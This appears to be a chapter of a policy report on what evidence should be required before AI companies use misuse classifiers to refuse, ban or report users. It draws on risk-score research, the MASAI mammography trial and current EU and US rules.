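The evidential standard is the kind and strength of evidence a system needs before anyone may use it for a given decision. Studies of risk scores and classifiers are often inconclusive, but an institution still has to decide what to do. The burden of proof determines which side loses in that case. The Dane County trial could not show whether the PSA had slightly raised or slightly lowered new arrests. If the tool's supporters had had to prove a benefit, the county would have dropped it. The county kept it, which in effect left the burden with the critics.

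### Outcome evidence first

Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's reform, argues that a practice is evidence-based only once researchers have studied its impacts. No misuse classifier appears to meet that standard yet.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, where an institution then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. It looks closely at eight cases, including COMPAS, a child protection score in Allegheny County, and a Facebook model of suicide risk that could lead to a welfare check. It finds at least partial evidence of the same seven problems in all eight. Two of the problems are that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, and that people may change their behaviour to get a better score.

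Wang and colleagues concluded in a draft that such systems are illegitimate by default, but softened this in the published version to the claim that the systems fail on their own terms. They object that campaigners have repeatedly had to prove harm, and they want developers and the institutions that use the systems to justify them first by answering 27 questions.

A good argument for this is that outsiders can rarely check a developer's figures. In 2017 Epic, a healthcare software company, released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wang and colleagues recount that hundreds of American hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. No patient could have discovered this discrepancy alone. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

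People who challenge an automated decision in court cannot rely on getting the evidence they need. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) explains that they need evidence to get access to a company's records, but that evidence is in the records. Their claims often fail before trial. A user who sued over a mistaken ban could face the same difficulty, so there is a strong case for requiring the company that holds the logs to provide the evidence.

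The argument covers only some uses of misuse classifiers. Wang and colleagues exclude models, such as essay-grading software, that imitate human judgements about something that already exists. A classifier that learns from written rules to label requests is more like the essay grader than COMPAS. But a company that uses a model to estimate whether a user will attack someone is predicting an individual's future, so the objections apply in full.

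Requiring outcome evidence before deployment also creates a practical problem, because nobody can observe a system's effects until it is used. A workable rule would have to allow trials, but some harms are too rare for any trial to measure.

### Acting before the evidence is in

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against setting the standard of evidence too high. The paper is about laws for AI developers, but much of its reasoning also applies to classifiers. If policymakers wait for proof, they will neglect harms that are hard to measure or have not happened yet. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay action for years. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record had led engineers to neglect safety warnings. Years without a biological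 attack could likewise lead people to neglect the risk of one.

The invented figures in the previous section show why someone might act early. For every 10 million requests, the classifier prevented 85 more units of harm than it caused if one dangerous request in ten would have led to an attack. If only one in 1,000 would have, it did about 9 units more harm than good. Someone who gives the first possibility even a 10 percent chance should switch the classifier on, because

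0.1 × 85 − 0.9 × 9 = +0.4

Precaution favours the refusal but weighs against automatically reporting every flag to the police. Even under the more dangerous assumption, automatic reporting would prevent about one attack, worth 950 units, while reporting about 10,000 people who were planning nothing, each counted as one unit of harm.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring documentation. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they argue against postponing process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Blocking a request resembles a substantive rule because it limits what a user can do, while keeping logs and admitting auditors are matters of process. Their argument therefore gives stronger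 support for studying classifiers now than for blocking any particular kind of request.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, reject precaution based on guesswork. Casper and colleagues quote them as arguing that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI mean little without past data to calibrate them. The 10 percent in the calculation above has no such data behind it either. And even if the average refusal does little harm, some do a lot, such as one that causes a vaccine researcher to lose a summer's work.

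A classifier justified as a precaution can also stay in place indefinitely, because the company can credit it if no attack happens and tighten the threshold if one does. An expiry date would help by letting the company switch the classifier on without outcome evidence, but requiring it to publish results by a fixed date or narrow what the classifier blocks.

### A standard that rises with the consequence

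A third position is that the standard should depend on what happens to the person after the flag. Wang and colleagues accept a version of this, and think a system needs more justification when its consequences are severe, when people have little choice about being subject to it, and when it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A user who gets a refusal can try another service, which people can't do with a police force.

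The table sketches what such a standard could look like for AI companies.

| Action | Evidence needed beforehand | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, or switch to a weaker model | Error rates on real traffic, including for specialists such as biologists, and expert stress tests | The block stays until its expiry date |
| Ban | All of the above, plus a human check of the individual case, a working appeal and data on how often banned users return | The account stays open, with monitoring |
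| Report to the police | All of the above, plus follow-up showing how many earlier reports concerned a real threat | No report without specific evidence of danger in the individual case |

The last row separates evidence about a system from evidence about a person. If a user names a school and a date, a reviewer can call the police at once without waiting for a study. Studies matter for less obvious cases, where a company uses general criteria to decide who seems dangerous.

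The strictest requirement in the table may be among the easiest to meet, because reports are few and each concerns someone the police can identify. Suppose the police told OpenAI what they found in 200 cases, roughly one quarter's referrals, and 20 involved a real threat. The share would be 10 percent, give or take about 4 points, which is clearly above the 1 in 100 needed under the earlier invented figures. One quarter of follow-up would be enough to show this, but it would not show how many attacks the reports prevented, and the police might be unwilling to share the results.

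Requiring stronger evidence for harsher actions works only if milder actions don't automatically lead to harsher ones. If several refusals trigger a ban, false flags that seemed harmless when they caused only a refusal become serious. A virologist who is falsely flagged once tends to be flagged again, so such a rule would ban many virologists. A company should therefore hold a flag to the standard for the harshest action it can trigger without new evidence.

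### Justifying a block and vouching for a model

A company with a misuse classifier makes two claims that are easy to confuse. It tells users that blocking some requests does more good than harm, and it tells everyone else that the classifier makes its model safe enough to release.

Suppose that a model without the classifier would contribute to ten serious attacks a year, and that the evidence shows only that the classifier would stop between one and nine of them. If refusals do little harm, that evidence is enough to justify keeping the classifier on, because preventing even one attack is worth it. But if the company has promised that its model will contribute to no more than two attacks a year, the evidence is too weak to justify releasing the model, because the company has to show that the classifier stops at least eight.

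The UK's AI Security Institute repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's safeguards. That should affect how much anyone relies on those safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it doesn't mean OpenAI should have switched them off.

The two claims also need different comparisons. A study of blocking compares the model with and without the classifier. But if the company would not have released the model without a classifier, the safety claim needs a comparison with no release. A classifier that stops half of all misuse looks good in the first comparison, even though releasing the model may have added the misuse that the classifier didn't stop.

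Precaution is therefore a reason to accept a block even when the evidence for it is limited, but to demand strong evidence from a developer who uses that block to justify a release.

### How many people would a trial need?

A randomised trial would be the most direct way to learn whether a classifier reduces harm. For an event that happens to a share p₁ of people without the classifier and p₂ with it, the number needed in each group is approximately

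n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This formula rearranges the earlier one for the minimum detectable effect and keeps the same 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. The table applies the formula to a common outcome and to rarer ones.

| Rate without the classifier | Rate with it | People in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 23% | about 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 47,000 |
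| 1 in a million | 1 in 2 million | about 47 million |

The first row uses Dane County's rearrest rate, but it also applies to any outcome that is common among flagged users, such as returning within a month with a reworded version of a blocked request. A large AI company could easily run that trial.

In the last row, about 47 harmful events would occur among 47 million people without the classifier, and about 23 or 24 among 47 million with it. The number of events determines what a trial can detect, so no shortcut in recruiting helps. Halving the harm is an optimistic assumption. If most blocked users went elsewhere and the classifier prevented only one event in ten, each group would need about 1.5 billion people.

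For catastrophic harms, researchers could instead test one step in the causal chain. They could give volunteers without specialist training a harmless task that needs similar skills to a dangerous one. Half would use the model with its classifier adapted to block help with the harmless task, and half would use the model without the classifier. If 50 percent of the unrestricted group and 30 percent of the restricted group succeeded, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Both groups should also have an open-weight model, because people blocked by a classifier could switch to one. The result would depend on how closely the task resembled the dangerous one, and paid volunteers may give up sooner than someone determined to do harm.

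### A trial of AI in breast screening

Medicine already has a large outcome trial of software that looks for rare dangers. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, an AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest.

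The researchers began by checking safety in the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.1 when they did not, with a false positive rate of 1.5 percent in both groups. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers presented it only as evidence that detection had not declined. By contrast, the premature report on the PSA in Kentucky announced a fall in arrests before many of the cases had closed.

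Later results were stronger. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 percent less reading to do, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

Finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit, because some tumours would never have made the woman ill. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* explains that these tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal, so their rate is a key measure of how well a screening programme works. For a misuse classifier, the nearest equivalent is an attack by someone whose requests it had let through.

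*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but chance could explain that difference.

The published rates imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group. By the formula above, a trial would need about 570,000 women in each group to detect a 12 percent fall reliably, more than ten times as many as MASAI had. It would probably need even more to detect a fall in deaths.

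MASAI could still be useful because it was a non-inferiority trial, which tested only whether AI-supported reading was worse than standard reading on interval cancers by more than a set margin. If AI nearly halves the reading work, a hospital has good reason to adopt it even if patients do no better.

AI companies could use the same design when they loosen a classifier. For example, before its August 2026 biology update, Anthropic could have run a non-inferiority trial comparing confirmed misuse under the old and new versions. If the new version allowed no more than a small, agreed increase in misuse, the reduced burden on biologists would be reason enough to keep it.

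### Tests for a classifier

A company can learn a good deal before its classifier blocks anyone by running it silently, in the shadow deployment described earlier. Staff can check a sample of the flags and count the mistakes, including separately for biologists and security researchers. They can also check how the main model answered the flagged requests. If it refused 900 of 1,000 by itself, the classifier would change only 100 answers. The test can't show how people respond to being blocked, and attackers have no reason yet to look for ways around the classifier.

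Silent running also doesn't reveal the dangerous requests that the classifier misses. To find those, reviewers have to read a random sample of unflagged traffic, but misses can be so rare that even a large sample contains none. In the earlier base-rate example, the classifier missed five dangerous requests in 10 million. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged requests would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding one. If they found none, they could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 unflagged requests were dangerous, so there could still be up to 3,000 misses in the 10 million.

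Sampling more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold makes the search more efficient. If three of the five missed requests were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged ones, reviewers who read all 10,000 would find those three. Reviewers still need a smaller random sample of the rest, because a well-disguised request may score very low. A different model could do the first reading, though it might miss the same requests.

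Once blocking begins, a company can run an experiment by randomising the order in which users get the classifier. Suppose it has 40 large groups of customers and switches the classifier on for ten randomly chosen groups each month. For the first three months, it can compare groups that have the classifier with groups that don't have it yet, and by the fourth month every group has it. Kentucky made its scores mandatory across the whole state at once, so researchers there had no such comparison. The company should put all of an organisation's accounts in the same group, or people will use a colleague's account to avoid the classifier. Someone with a second account in another group could still make the effect harder to measure.

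After the launch, researchers can use the design of the Facebook study to compare users whose first risky requests fell just on either side of the threshold. Suitable outcomes include whether the user tries again with different wording, finishes a legitimate project, or later does something that reviewers confirm as misuse. This would help show whether a refusal makes people give up. Researchers would learn little about the most dangerous requests, and they would need more people than in a randomised trial to get the same precision.

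All of these results go out of date. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* later found that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent. The share of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed, given that score was about 45 percent with both versions.

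Classifiers are updated too often for a long trial of each version. A company could repeat the accuracy tests for every update and run outcome studies only for major changes, such as a new subject area or a harsher action. Even an unchanged classifier needs a new test after a set period, because attackers learn to evade it, open-weight models catch up, and its effect may fade, as the effect of Kentucky's reform did.

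### Withholding a safeguard

Any trial with a comparison group leaves some people without the safeguard. Doctors generally accept this when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The child protection trial described earlier met that condition. The children in the comparison group turned out to be worse off, but nobody knew that beforehand or would have found out without the trial.

Withholding a misuse classifier from some accounts in a trial is harder to justify, because the people at risk are mostly not users and, unlike patients in a medical trial, cannot consent. An attacker who learned which accounts were unguarded could also exploit them. For requests that could help someone kill thousands of people, leaving a group of accounts unprotected would be indefensible, and the trial would be too small to detect the effect.

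Companies can usually avoid the problem by comparing two safeguards. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every scan in both groups. A company could likewise test a new classifier against the old one, or a strict threshold against a looser one. Anthropic, for example, blocks some probably benign requests as a safety margin. It could let a random half of these through and review what happened to learn how much protection the margin provides. The greatest risk would come from requests that only look benign, so the trial should exclude the most dangerous topics.

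A company that blocks users without running a trial is still experimenting on them without their consent, and it has no comparison group. A company can announce that a trial is under way without revealing who is in which group. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if one group does clearly worse.

### What current rules require

None of the main rules now in force or agreed requires a company to show that a misuse classifier reduces harm.

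The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses. These include law enforcement, employment and border management, so some criminal risk scores will probably qualify. A classifier that a company runs on its own chatbot does not clearly fit the category. High-risk systems will need risk management, accuracy testing and human oversight, and their providers will have to monitor them after launch, but the Act does not require proof that they improve outcomes.

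An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has also delayed those duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to the need to have technical standards ready first.

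The Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models matter more for misuse classifiers. Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the EU fully required reports on how AI systems are used after release, and that none fully required independent risk assessments. The EU may now be better placed to enforce its requirements, since Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office among the July changes.

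The Digital Services Act gives users more direct help. Besides the explanations and appeals described earlier, it requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to pay for independent audits. These duties produce evidence about wrongful removals, but much less about the harm that moderation prevents. It is also unclear how far the law applies to a chatbot's refusals.

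In the United States, the main commitments are voluntary. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls, a company team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The auditor is to assess whether the controls work, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

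The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

An auditor checking whether a classifier works could confirm that it runs on every request and catches 95 percent of a test set, which would be a validation study. To judge whether it prevents harm, the auditor would need samples of unflagged traffic, the results of staggered launches and the outcomes of police referrals. None of the dated commitments Stan lists mentions access to these.
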